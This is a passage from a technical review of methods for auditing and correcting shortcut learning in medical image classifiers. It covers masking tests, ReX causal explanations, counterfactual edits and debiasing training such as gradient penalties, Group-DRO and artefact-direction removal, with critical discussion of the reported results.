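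Real pairs of images allow a comparison without a generator. Cooke and colleagues found NIH patients who had one X-ray without findings and another, taken within two years, that showed one of the diseases. They used three networks to measure how similar the images in each pair were. The edited images were closer to the originals than the real follow-ups were according to one network, but less close according to another. For a shortcut test, comparing how much the classifier's output changes in edited and real pairs would be more useful. A much larger change in the edited pairs would suggest an artefact of the generator. Similar changes would be harder to interpret, because the patient's treatment and position may also differ between the real X-rays.

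## Tests that mask or transplant pixels

Blacking out part of an image, or moving pixel values from one patient's image into another's, lets the auditor choose every pixel that changes. With a generator, the auditor cannot be sure what else changed. But masking and transplanting produce images that no scanner would, and a classifier may respond to their unnatural appearance.

### Hiding the lungs, or everything else

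Doctors look for pneumonia in the lungs, so a classifier that still detects it when the lungs are blacked out must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports this test on 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest, with lung outlines from a segmentation network. The researchers made five versions of the collection: the full images, two with the lungs hidden (along their outline or with a rectangle around both), and two that kept only the lungs or only the rectangle. They trained convolutional networks on each version to detect five conditions, then tested them on every version.

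In *Mask of Truth*, the network trained on full images detected pleural effusion with an AUC of 0.91 when the whole image was visible, 0.86 when the lungs were hidden, and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. For all five conditions, this network did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

The lungs do contain useful information, despite the figure of 0.47. Networks trained and tested on the same version of the images all reached at least 0.85 for effusion, including those given only the lungs. Either the full-image network had not learned to use the lungs by themselves, or the unfamiliar black surroundings disrupted it.

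Some of the accuracy that remains after the lungs are blacked out also comes from real evidence of disease. An effusion collects around the lung and can lie outside the lung's outline. The heart sits between the lungs, so an enlarged heart stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out. The shape of the black area may also be informative, because fluid that obscures the bottom of a lung could shorten the outline.

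The result for pneumonia with the whole rectangle hidden is more convincing. Networks trained and tested on these images reached an AUC of 0.74, although little more than the shoulders, the upper abdomen and the image borders remained. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and projection reached 0.60, so the visible parts of the image contained more than those three facts. But a network trained without lungs can only use what is left, so its score shows that PadChest contains spurious correlates of pneumonia, not that an ordinary classifier relies on them to the same degree. The researchers also tested an ordinary classifier, the network trained on full images, by enlarging the black area step by step. Its AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until nothing was visible.

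The cues did not seem to work on images from another dataset. On 22,004 NIH X-rays, the networks trained with the rectangle hidden had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. However, the NIH images were unmasked, and the first group had trained only on masked images, which may also have lowered its AUCs.

A radiology resident read 75 of the PadChest images. In those with the lungs hidden, the resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions, and one of those two was an enlarged heart. One reader is weak evidence, but the networks were clearly using features that doctors do not normally look for.

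The researchers also made SHAP maps by blacking out patches. In an X-ray with a pacemaker, the map for cardiomegaly highlighted both the pacemaker and the heart, so a classifier can use a shortcut and disease evidence in the same image. The paper describes pacemakers and enlarged hearts as correlated but not causally linked, although heart disease can lead to both, which makes the pacemaker a trace of treatment. A pacemaker is easy to recognise, but when the lungs were hidden, the maps highlighted places at the edge of the image for no apparent reason.

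### The right region but the wrong feature

A masking test can also make a classifier look better than it is. The same researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 1,345 retinal photographs. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre.

Networks trained and tested on photographs without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle hid the disc. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.68 with the full photograph. One would hope for these results from a classifier that doesn't use shortcuts.

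The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the photographs of patients with glaucoma. The smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. These networks evidently treated a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone is not one. Disc size varies between populations, so this shortcut could harm groups that are rare in the training data. The enlargement also exposed a thin ring of retina that was absent from these networks' training images, which may account for part of the effect. In either case, hiding the disc had shown where the useful information was, but not which property of the disc the networks used.

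### When the black patch changes the diagnosis

Masking tests rely on the assumption that a covered region stops contributing to the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks instead seemed to classify some images by the pattern of the masks, and gave a wrong answer whichever small part was covered. The paper calls this missingness bias. Choosing a baseline for attribution maps raises a similar problem, because there is no pixel value that represents missing information.

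*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour but changed its diagnosis to "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. An auditor who covered a hospital token and saw the same change could easily attribute it to the token rather than to the masking.

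The bias measures how much random masking changes the share of the classifier's predictions that each class receives. If p is a class's share for the original images and q its share for the masked ones, the bias is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all classes. For a classifier that finds tumours in 50% of the original scans but 10% of the masked ones, this is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged.

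Training the classifier on masked images can reduce the bias, but then the auditor is no longer examining the original classifier. Sridhar's team leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. If z is the list of raw class scores, the corrected scores are Wz + b, which has only six adjustable numbers when there are two classes. The team fits these numbers so that a masked image gets the same diagnosis as the original. The correction reduced the bias for brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue.

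The correction has a drawback in shortcut tests because it treats every change of diagnosis after masking as an error, even though covering most of a tumour should change the diagnosis. It can remove a general tendency to answer "healthy" without showing whether the black patches or the loss of real evidence caused it.

Masking other regions of the same size is a useful control. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports an audit that masked 12.5% of each image. Masking the regions that seemed relevant to the diagnosis lowered accuracy more than masking random regions in all but one combination of network and dataset. On a finer grid, random masking sometimes lowered accuracy more, which may be a sign, according to the paper, that the masked images were too unlike the training data.

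The control mask should match the shape of the test mask as well as its area. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), removing scattered squares at random lowered accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. Grey patches distorted the output less than black ones.

### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the diagnosis

When researchers black out the lungs, they choose the region to test in advance. ReX, a tool developed mainly at King's College London, searches for the region instead. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on commercial products whose internals are secret.

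*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a set of pixels for which the classifier still returns the original class when a fixed masking value replaces all other pixels. No smaller part of the set can be enough to do this. Later work calls it a minimal sufficient pixel set. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds the opposite test, in which a set is necessary if masking only those pixels changes the class. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

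The invented classifier from earlier, with log-odds of 1.39 L + 2.94 M, illustrates these definitions. Suppose an X-ray has both the opacity and the marker, and masking a feature makes it absent. Masking the opacity leaves log-odds of +1.56, which is still a diagnosis of disease, so the marker is sufficient. Masking the marker instead gives −1.56, which reverses the diagnosis, so the marker is also necessary. The complete explanation is therefore the marker alone, even though the opacity accounts for almost a third of the attribution.

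Sufficient sets can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumothorax whenever it finds either air around the lung or a chest drain. In an X-ray with both, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The complete explanation contains both, but an auditor who looks at only one sufficient set may see only the air and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses no shortcut.

Checking every possible set of pixels would take too long, so ReX approximates. It cuts the image into four random rectangles and masks them in every combination, querying the classifier each time. A rectangle that is sufficient by itself gets a responsibility of 1. In the example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, so each gets 1/5. ReX then divides the responsible rectangles into smaller ones and repeats the process. By default, it does all this from 20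 different random divisions and averages the results to score every pixel. Finally, it starts with a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of their scores until the original class returns. For a complete explanation, it also removes the same pixels from the original image and keeps removing more until the class changes.

In one photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the classifier to output "bus". Sufficient sets of pixels are often tiny, and the classifier's confidence may be low when only those pixels are shown. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph of a washbasin for which confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04, although "washbasin" was still the top class. In another photograph, a small set of pixels was sufficient for "ladybug", but restoring a few more changed the output to "newt". A set that is sufficient against a black background may therefore not determine the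 classifier's output for the real image.

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared ReX with other methods in *MRxaI*, using brain scans of 110 patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They measured the overlap between each explanation and a radiologist's outline of the tumour with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. ReX averaged 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.33, SHAP 0.27 and LIME 0.16. As with heatmaps, a low overlap can result from a flaw in the classifier, and this one sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of cancer. ReX explanations occasionally had straight edges, which came from its search procedure rather than the tumour.

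### What "causal" means in ReX

ReX relies on a formal theory of causation, but its causal model has only two levels, with pixels as the causes and the classifier's output as the effect. The model has no variables for the disease, the hospital or the treatment, so ReX, like a heatmap, cannot show whether the disease produced a feature.

The model also assumes that pixels do not cause one another. Chockler and colleagues defend this by arguing that classifiers work on data, "not over what the image represents", and that covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. That is right for an image file, but one cause in a patient can change many pixels together. A ReX explanation is therefore causal only in that its pixels cause the classifier's output, and it cannot replace a patient counterfactual.

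### The case against generators

ReX is poorly suited to images that a classifier calls healthy. If the classifier also calls a completely black scan healthy, the smallest set of pixels sufficient for that label is empty. For these images, an auditor would rather know what would have changed the diagnosis, and most researchers use a generator to find out.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that using a generator to explain a classifier explains one black box with another. When a generated image changes the diagnosis, the edit may reflect what the classifier responds to, what the generator has learned about typical images, or an accident of the optimisation. RoentMod, for example, enlarged hearts when nobody had requested it. Generators also need large training collections, which are scarce in medicine.

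Kelly's team deliberately gives up realism. They argue that the most informative image for an audit is one that differs only slightly from the original but that the classifier labels as diseased, even if no doctor would. If a small change that looks nothing like a tumour produces a diagnosis of "tumour", the audit has exposed a fault in the classifier.

### Moving pixels towards a tumour's values

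Their method needs a collection of images that the classifier calls diseased, with a ReX explanation for each. Given an image that the classifier calls healthy, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the diseased image closest to it.
2. Collect the pixel values in that image's explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the explanation's centre. A clinician can choose a different place.
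4. Move each pixel inside the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and query the classifier.
5. If the diagnosis stays the same, take larger steps. If the image gets too far from the original, try a larger rectangle.
6. Once the diagnosis changes, smooth the outline of the patch. If no rectangle works, return nothing.

Suppose the explanation's pixels have brightness between 0.70 and 0.85, and a pixel in the healthy scan has a value of 0.40. The method first raises that value towards 0.70 and goes higher only if necessary. This transfers the tumour's brightness but not its shape or texture, so a classifier that depends on texture may not respond.

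Every new value can be traced to an explanation of a real image, and an auditor can restrict the edit to one structure. But the explanations come from masked images. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) acknowledge that almost every image that ReX tests lies outside the training distribution. They take the classifiers' sensible answers on these images as a sign of robustness, and note that the resulting pixel sets nearly always overlap the object that people had outlined. This is reasonable evidence for everyday photographs. Brain scans vary much less, and Blake's team warned that a classifier trained on them may be too sensitive to masking.

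### Measuring how far an edit goes

An edit counts as a success if it changes the diagnosis and stays within a given distance of the original, so the success rate depends on the choice of distance.

The simplest distance measure, L2, is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. Changing 100 pixels by 0.2 each gives √(100 × 0.04) = 2. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each also gives 2, although the first edit may be an obvious spot and the second invisible.

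LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is meant to match human judgement better. It runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images have a distance of 0, and larger distances mean less similar images. Because LPIPS is a black box, Kelly's team used L2 to choose the closest diseased image and kept LPIPS for the evaluation. LPIPS distances have no medical meaning, and a distance of 0.25 between brain scans is not directly comparable with 0.25 between skin photographs.

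The team tested 560 brain slices and 277 skin images that classifiers had labelled negative, some of them wrongly. With complete explanations, the method changed the diagnosis for 85% of the brain slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48.

The comparison methods were GANterfactual, which generates images with a pair of competing networks, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. Both could change diagnoses, but they usually altered the image much more than the new method did. On the brain slices, GANterfactual produced no successful edit within the largest L2 distance considered. On the skin images, both generators succeeded more often than the new method once larger distances were allowed. So did pasting in the complete explanation from the nearest diseased image, which sometimes replaced the entire mole.

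GANterfactual's images were also far more alike than the originals. The model had apparently learned one transformation that worked on nearly every image, which supports the complaint about generators' tendencies. MoPaDi's outputs also tended to be more alike than the originals on skin images, but they were less alike on brain slices.

The design of the comparison favours the new method in some respects. The method's search limits the distance and changes only one patch, while a generator may redraw every pixel slightly. Both generators ran with default settings, and the collections were small for training them. The comparison also leaves out editors such as FastDiME and RadEdit, which use masks to confine their changes. The results are good evidence that small edits can change these classifiers' diagnoses, but weaker evidence that generators in general cannot make such edits.

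A more serious gap is that an edit counts as successful if it changes the diagnosis and stays close to the original image, which does not show that it reveals what the classifier normally uses. The brain classifier had previously treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, and Blake's team suspected that sharp edges were confusing it. A bright rectangle also has sharp edges, and if they cause the diagnosis of "tumour", the edit has found a real weakness, but perhaps not one that affects ordinary scans. A useful control would be to fill the same rectangle with values from healthy scans. Another would be to test the method on a classifier with a planted artefact and see whether it helps an auditor find that artefact.

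### Realistic or traceable edits

In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) argue for replacing regions with generated content instead of black or blurred patches. They say that black patches can take an image outside the training distribution, while a blurred patch may look so much like the original that the region's importance is underestimated. Their method, CLEAR Image, generates a healthy version of a diseased X-ray and substitutes its regions into the original in different combinations. A regression then estimates how much each region contributes to the classifier's probability. The method also identifies cases in which several regions are each sufficient for the classification, like the air and the drain.

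One method for chest X-rays keeps only the generated lungs and blends them into the original image, which prevents the generator from altering anything outside the lungs. A token in the corner is therefore the same in both versions, so swapping it has no effect and the method cannot reveal it as a shortcut.

In *MRxaI*, Blake and colleagues, the developers of ReX, wrote that replacing pixels with zeros or averages is not clinically meaningful, and suggested using a generative model to fill the gaps with healthy-looking tissue. Three years later, Kelly and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, rejected generators for audits. The two positions are compatible if the aims differ. A doctor who wants to know how a tumour changes a scan needs realistic tissue, while an auditor looking for any weakness in a classifier can use a crude patch.

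An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a particular token on ordinary X-rays has reason to try replacing it with black, grey and generated fillings, because each disturbs the image differently. If all three lower the probability of disease, and do so much less when they replace a similar area nearby, the filling is unlikely to be responsible. If only the black filling lowers it, missingness bias is the more likely explanation.

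## Training classifiers to rely on disease evidence

When developers find a shortcut in an audit, they can try to train the classifier not to rely on it. Some methods change the training images, as in the retraining with RoentMod. Others change the loss or the network's internal features, using an expert's outline of the disease, labels for the shortcut, or a causal model. To test such a method, researchers need images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis. They should also measure accuracy on ordinary images, where it may fall if the classifier stops using a shortcut that helped.

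### Penalising gradients outside an expert's outline

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had experts mark the pixels that should not matter. For one image, their loss is

−log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²,

where Aᵢ is 1 if pixel i is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and the θⱼ are the network's parameters. The first term is the usual classification loss and the third keeps the parameters small. The second term grows when a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the output. The team did not require large gradients inside the outline, because a confident classifier can have small gradients even for relevant pixels.

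They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, about the level of a network trained on digits without squares. Because the shade was random in the test images, this result does not depend on how any heatmap looks.

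Choosing λ₁ is difficult because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a classifier scores better on them by using it. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms similar in size. They warn that the network does no better than guessing when the value is much larger.

The penalty can fail when the shortcut and the disease always occur together. Suppose a marker pixel M is +1 in every ill patient's image and −1 in every healthy patient's, and a network calculates

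log-odds of disease = 6 × tanh(5M),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. Changing the marker moves the log-odds from −6 to +6, but the curve is so flat at both ends that its slope there is only about 0.005. Even with λ₁ = 1,000, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty adds only about 0.03 to the loss. A classifier that ignored the marker and used an opacity that is right for 80% of patients would have a loss of 0.50. Training would therefore still favour the marker. Images in which marker and disease disagree would expose this solution, but the training set has none.

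### Confining the counterfactual to the outline

In *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to gradient penalties. They argue that correlations between the expert's features and the shortcut can bias the gradient, so that the classifier matches the expert only by association. Instead, they penalise any change outside the outline in the classifier's counterfactual, an edited version of the image that changes its prediction.

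For each training image x, the method searches for the image x* that minimises

classification loss for the opposite diagnosis + α × distance from x.

It then adds up the absolute changes from x to x* outside the radiologist's outline. Training minimises this total, called the alignment loss, together with the ordinary classification loss. The alignment loss is high if erasing a token in the corner is the easiest way to flip the diagnosis. Unlike a gradient, x* can reflect large changes to the image, although the search for x* also follows gradients and could get stuck where the output is flat.

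Training requires knowing how x* changes with the network's parameters. There is no explicit formula for x*, but it minimizes the search objective, so the objective's gradient with respect to the pixels is zero there and must stay zero as the parameters change. This gives a linear equation, Hz = b, where z describes how x* changes, H contains the objective's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and b contains the negative mixed derivatives with respect to pixels and parameters. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, H would have 2.5 billion entries, so the team uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors. They acknowledge that training still takes a lot of computation.

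In the full version, the network first predicts attributes that radiologists use, such as a spiky margin, and then bases its diagnosis on them. The method applies an alignment loss to each step.

The team tested the method on lung nodules in CT scans (731 training and 244 test images) and breast masses in mammograms (691 and 200). They planted a "+" in the corner of malignant training images and a "−" in the corner of benign ones, but assigned the symbols at random in the validation and test images. In the table, "inside" is the share of the heatmap's highlighted area that fell within the radiologists' annotation.

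| Training method | Lung: inside | Lung: accuracy | Breast: inside | Breast: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 53.5% | 14.3% | 59.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.4% | 65.6% | 8.4% | 55.9% |
| Alignment loss | 58.7% | 70.1% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Alignment loss and attributes | 75.1% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Network sees only the annotated area | 100% | 78.9% | 100% | 72.6% |

The accuracy figures are the better evidence, because a random symbol cannot help a classifier. When the team trained the full version without any symbol, its accuracy was 70.7% for lungs and 65.2% for breasts, so planting the symbol did not lower its accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on images where the symbol still matches the diagnosis. A classifier that relied only on the symbol would be right every time on those images, so the full version could be much less accurate by comparison.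 They also did not swap the symbol on individual images and count how many diagnoses changed.

The comparison with the gradient penalty is doubtful. The network trained with this penalty scored 65.6% on lung nodules, with no noticeable variation between runs, and another comparison method scored 34.3%, so the two scores add up to almost exactly 100%. The gradient penalty's score and another comparison method's score also add up to 100% on brain MRI (73.0% and 27.0%) and breast ultrasound (67.9% and 32.1%). This is what one would expect if the penalised network gave every image the same diagnosis and the other network always gave the opposite one. A penalty that was too strong could have caused this. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence about well-tuned gradient penalties, and the new method's 72.2% is less than seven points better than giving every image the same diagnosis.

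The random symbols in the validation images are another advantage developers seldom have. They let a team choose settings based on performance on images where the shortcut fails, but only if somebody already knows about the shortcut.

### Training for the group with the highest loss

If the training data include some patients for whom the shortcut fails, developers can give those patients more weight. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, combined this approach with counterfactual images. They added a black dot to the centre of chest X-rays, mostly those with pneumonia, which produced four groups:

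| | With dot | Without dot |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 5,413 | 1,526 |
| Healthy | 883 | 7,968 |

A classifier that only detected the dot would be right for 85% of these images and wrong for every image in the two smaller groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the smaller groups have little influence. Group-DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires a label for whether each image contains the artefact, but not the artefact's location.

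The second dataset used real medical devices in place of the dot. Devices appeared in 2,600 of 2,860 X-rays with a pleural effusion and 350 of 3,806 healthy ones. In both datasets, the group-robust classifier did better than the ordinary one in the two smaller groups, where the shortcut fails, and about as well in the larger groups. This is good evidence that group-robust training helps.

To examine what each classifier relied on, the team trained a CycleGAN to change its diagnosis, then ran a separate artefact detector, d, on the original image x and the altered image x′. Their Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) is

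SCLS = |d(x) − d(x′)|.

If the detector gives a probability of 0.95 for a dot before the edit and 0.10 after it, the score is 0.85. The average score fell from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.12 with Group-DRO for the dots, and from 0.76 to 0.22 for the devices. Standard measures of the counterfactuals hardly changed, so they would not have revealed this difference. For the dots, the original and altered images were about 98% similar with both classifiers, and both classifiers changed their output by more than 0.9.

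However, the score measures the edited images directly and the classifier only indirectly. As with the rulers in the original Progressive Exaggeration, the CycleGAN's discriminators may lead the generator to change the dot even if the classifier does not use it. This affects both classifiers, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone. The score can also be too low. Fathi and colleagues later obtained low scores by steering the generator away from the dot, although their classifier relied on it almost entirely. The device detector was also imperfect, with an AUC of 0.82. A more direct test would add or remove the dot without changing the lungs.

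### Finding and correcting a shortcut inside the network

Outlines and group labels are of little use against a shortcut that nobody has noticed. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cycle called Reveal2Revise that looks for shortcuts, labels the affected images, corrects the network and tests it again.

One search method calculates how much each internal feature contributed to each prediction, then groups images with similar patterns. An unusual group may consist of skin photographs with band-aids. Another method shows the image regions where a particular internal feature contributed most to predictions. This second method found that a network estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays was using the letter "L", which marks the left side. The dataset shows all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand. The grouping method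 had missed this shortcut.

Next, the team fits a linear classifier to find the artefact's direction h in one layer, as Kim and colleagues did for concepts. Tracing that direction back to the pixels produces a mask, which can supply the outline for a gradient penalty. A second type of correction, ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation), changes the activations. One version adds the artefact direction to every image's activations during further training, so that the direction no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. Another version removes the direction when the network is in use and requires no further training.

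To test the corrections, the team added text to skin images of one class, trained three networks, and then added the same text to every test image. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Correction | Attribution on the text | Accuracy with text on every image | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| | Gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
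| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| | Gradient penalty | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
| | Artefact direction added in training | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

These results show that a heatmap can be a poor guide to whether a correction worked. For VGG-16, the gradient penalty removed most of the attribution from the text, but the network still misclassified two thirds of the images that contained it. For EfficientNet-B0, adding the artefact direction raised accuracy by 49 percentage points but left the heatmap almost unchanged. The team retrained only the last layers, which may explain why VGG-16 could not learn an alternative to the text. Most of the successful corrections lowered accuracy on the original images by one to five percentage points.

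The gains were much smaller for real band-aids. With the gradient penalty, VGG-16's accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid rose from 71.5% to 74.4%, while its accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy with the band-aid stayed at 80.1%. Pasted band-aids can hide part of the lesion, so even a classifier without the shortcut would make some more errors.

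### Labelling more images with less work

The 2025 extension by Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, mainly reduces the amount of labelling. It starts with a few known examples of an artefact, calculates the direction h, and gives every other image the score

bias score = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the list of activations for image x. People then check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and recalculate the direction. In this way the team found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed.

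The best direction for finding an artefact may not be the best for removing it. A linear classifier's weights separate images with and without the artefact well, but they can also include features that only cancel noise, like the suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues described. For corrections, the team recommends using the covariance between the activations and the artefact label to compute the direction, as the Pattern method does.

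They planted a different artefact in each of three image collections: a black circle like a microscope's field of view in 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp in 10% of endoscopy images showing disease, and extra brightness in 10% of chest X-rays with an enlarged heart. They also planted a burst of constant signal in electrocardiograms. One correction removes the artefact direction only from images that seem to contain the artefact. With this correction, a ResNet-50 network achieved the following accuracies:

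| Images | Planted artefact | Without artefact | Artefact in every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Black circle | 87% | 60% |
| Endoscopy | Timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 81% | 76% |

Before the correction, a network trained on the skin images with planted circles had an accuracy of 87% without the circle and 28% with it. The correction therefore removed much of the network's reliance on the circle with no obvious drawback, but the corrected network's accuracy still fell by 27 points when the circle appeared. As in 2023, inserting the artefact into test images is a real intervention.

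Searching for shortcuts by looking for unusual behaviour can miss strong ones, because a shortcut that the network uses for a large share of images is not unusual. Pahde and colleagues found that dominant artefacts, such as the timestamp, might not stand out as outliers, and they suggest examining the network's typical strategies as well. An unusual group may also reflect a rare but valid sign of disease. A medical expert has to decide which groups are shortcuts, because the activations contain no information about how a feature arose.

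### Backdoor adjustment and the missing confounder

Backdoor adjustment starts from a causal graph. The formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) × P(z),

where do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it, and z runs over the values of the confounder. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the method as controlling for every variable that causes both X and Y.

In the invented collection with two sites, the probability of disease for a patient with an opacity is 98.7% at the referral centre, where every X-ray has a token, and 17.4% at the clinic, where none has. Each site supplies half the patients, so the formula gives the two probabilities equal weight and they average 58%. Without an opacity, the probabilities are 82.6% and 1.3%, which average 42%. The classifier's adjusted output therefore depends only on the opacity, and with a threshold of 50% the diagnosis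 is correct for 80% of patients. This is down from 95% in the original collection, but accuracy no longer drops to 50% at the new hospital, where the token is unrelated to the disease.

The disease causes the opacity, so painting an opacity onto an X-ray does not make the patient ill. If Y is the disease itself, setting the opacity leaves the probability of Y unchanged. The 58% is therefore a prediction averaged over sites, not an effect of the opacity on the patient.

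The calculation also requires a record of the site. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) notes that backdoor adjustment is hard to apply directly because the confounder is usually unobserved, so researchers must first identify it and estimate its distribution.

In *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the network learn a substitute for z. They divide its features into two branches, labelled causal and confounding. They train the causal branch to predict the diagnosis and the confounding branch to give every diagnosis the same probability. They then add confounding features from randomly chosen X-rays to an image's causal features and train the network to predict that image's correct diagnosis from the combination. The added features stand in for z, and the team assumes that all their values are equally common.

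A real confounder helps to predict the diagnosis. Including a hospital token in the causal branch lowers that branch's loss and makes it easier to keep the confounding branch uninformative. Training therefore favors putting the token among the "causal" features, even though it is not evidence of disease. Mixing in uninformative features from other patients would not correct this. The method may still make a classifier less sensitive to irrelevant variation, but it performs the adjustment in the formula only if the confounding branch captures the real confounder.

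The experiments by Nie and colleagues cannot settle their claim about confounders. On NIH X-rays, their method had an average AUC of 0.857 over 14 findings, compared with 0.850 for the best earlier method, and removing both of the new components lowered it to 0.812. But the training and test images came from the same collection, where shortcuts can raise the AUC. They support the claim with heatmaps and do not test the classifier on images where a token or device no longer predicts the diagnosis.

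### Teaching a heatmap to look like the lungs

Some researchers train the heatmap directly. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, used a discriminator that learns to distinguish real lung masks from the classifier's heatmaps. The classifier's loss is

classification loss − 0.5 × log D(heatmap),

where D is the discriminator's probability that the map is a real mask. If D is 0.2, the second term adds 0.80 to the loss, and if D is 0.9 it adds only 0.05. The classifier is therefore rewarded for heatmaps shaped like lungs. The discriminator and the masks are needed only during training.

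In a retrained DenseNet-121 network, the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. Small rotations changed the diagnosis in 9.8% of tests, down from 11.8%. The team also retrained the network of Nie and colleagues, which began with 34.6% of its heatmap outside the lungs, so by this measure its causal design had brought no advantage over an ordinary DenseNet.

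None of these figures shows that the classifier stopped relying on a shortcut. "Framing sensitivity" measures the share of the heatmap outside the lungs, which the training was designed to reduce. The rotations kept any tokens and borders in the image. The team used a single collection, with no external test and no images in which a known shortcut failed, so it is also unknown how much performance the classifier would lose without a shortcut. They enlarged small classes with flipped, rotated, brightened and blurred copies before dividing the images into training and test halves. Copies of the same X-ray could therefore appear in both halves and raise the F1 score.

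In August 2026, Batchuluun and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a simpler penalty, which applies only if more of the heatmap lies outside the lungs than inside. They also altered images by blurring the lungs, shuffling them in a grid of 16 tiles, or halving their brightness. A further loss encourages these three changes to affect the output equally, so that the classifier does not depend too heavily on any one of texture, shape or brightness. The F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931. However, a classifier that uses all three properties equally could still rely on a chest drain instead of disease evidence, because a drain has all three too.

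### A shortcut inside the outline

Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumothorax only by detecting a chest drain, and the visible drain lies entirely within the lung mask. The gradient penalty is zero because the classifier's gradients outside the mask are zero. The alignment loss is also zero because the smallest change that flips the diagnosis erases the drain, which is inside the mask. The heatmap stays within the lungs, so the classifier satisfies all the losses based on location, but it still misses pneumothorax in patients who have not yet received a drain.

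A tighter outline around the air would help, but it has to be precise because the drain often lies right beside the air. Liu's team used rectangular annotations around the nodule or mass, which can include surrounding tissue. Even a perfect outline cannot exclude diffuse features, such as a scanner's texture or the brightness of the image, because they are present in the diseased tissue as well as around it. Pahde and colleagues did not apply the gradient penalty to the brightened X-rays because no mask could isolate the artefact.

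In a deep network, the value of each cell in a last-layer heatmap depends on a much larger area of the image than the block the cell covers. A cell over the lung can therefore carry information about a token near the edge. Training the heatmap to stay inside the lungs may change where the network represents the token without changing whether the network uses it.

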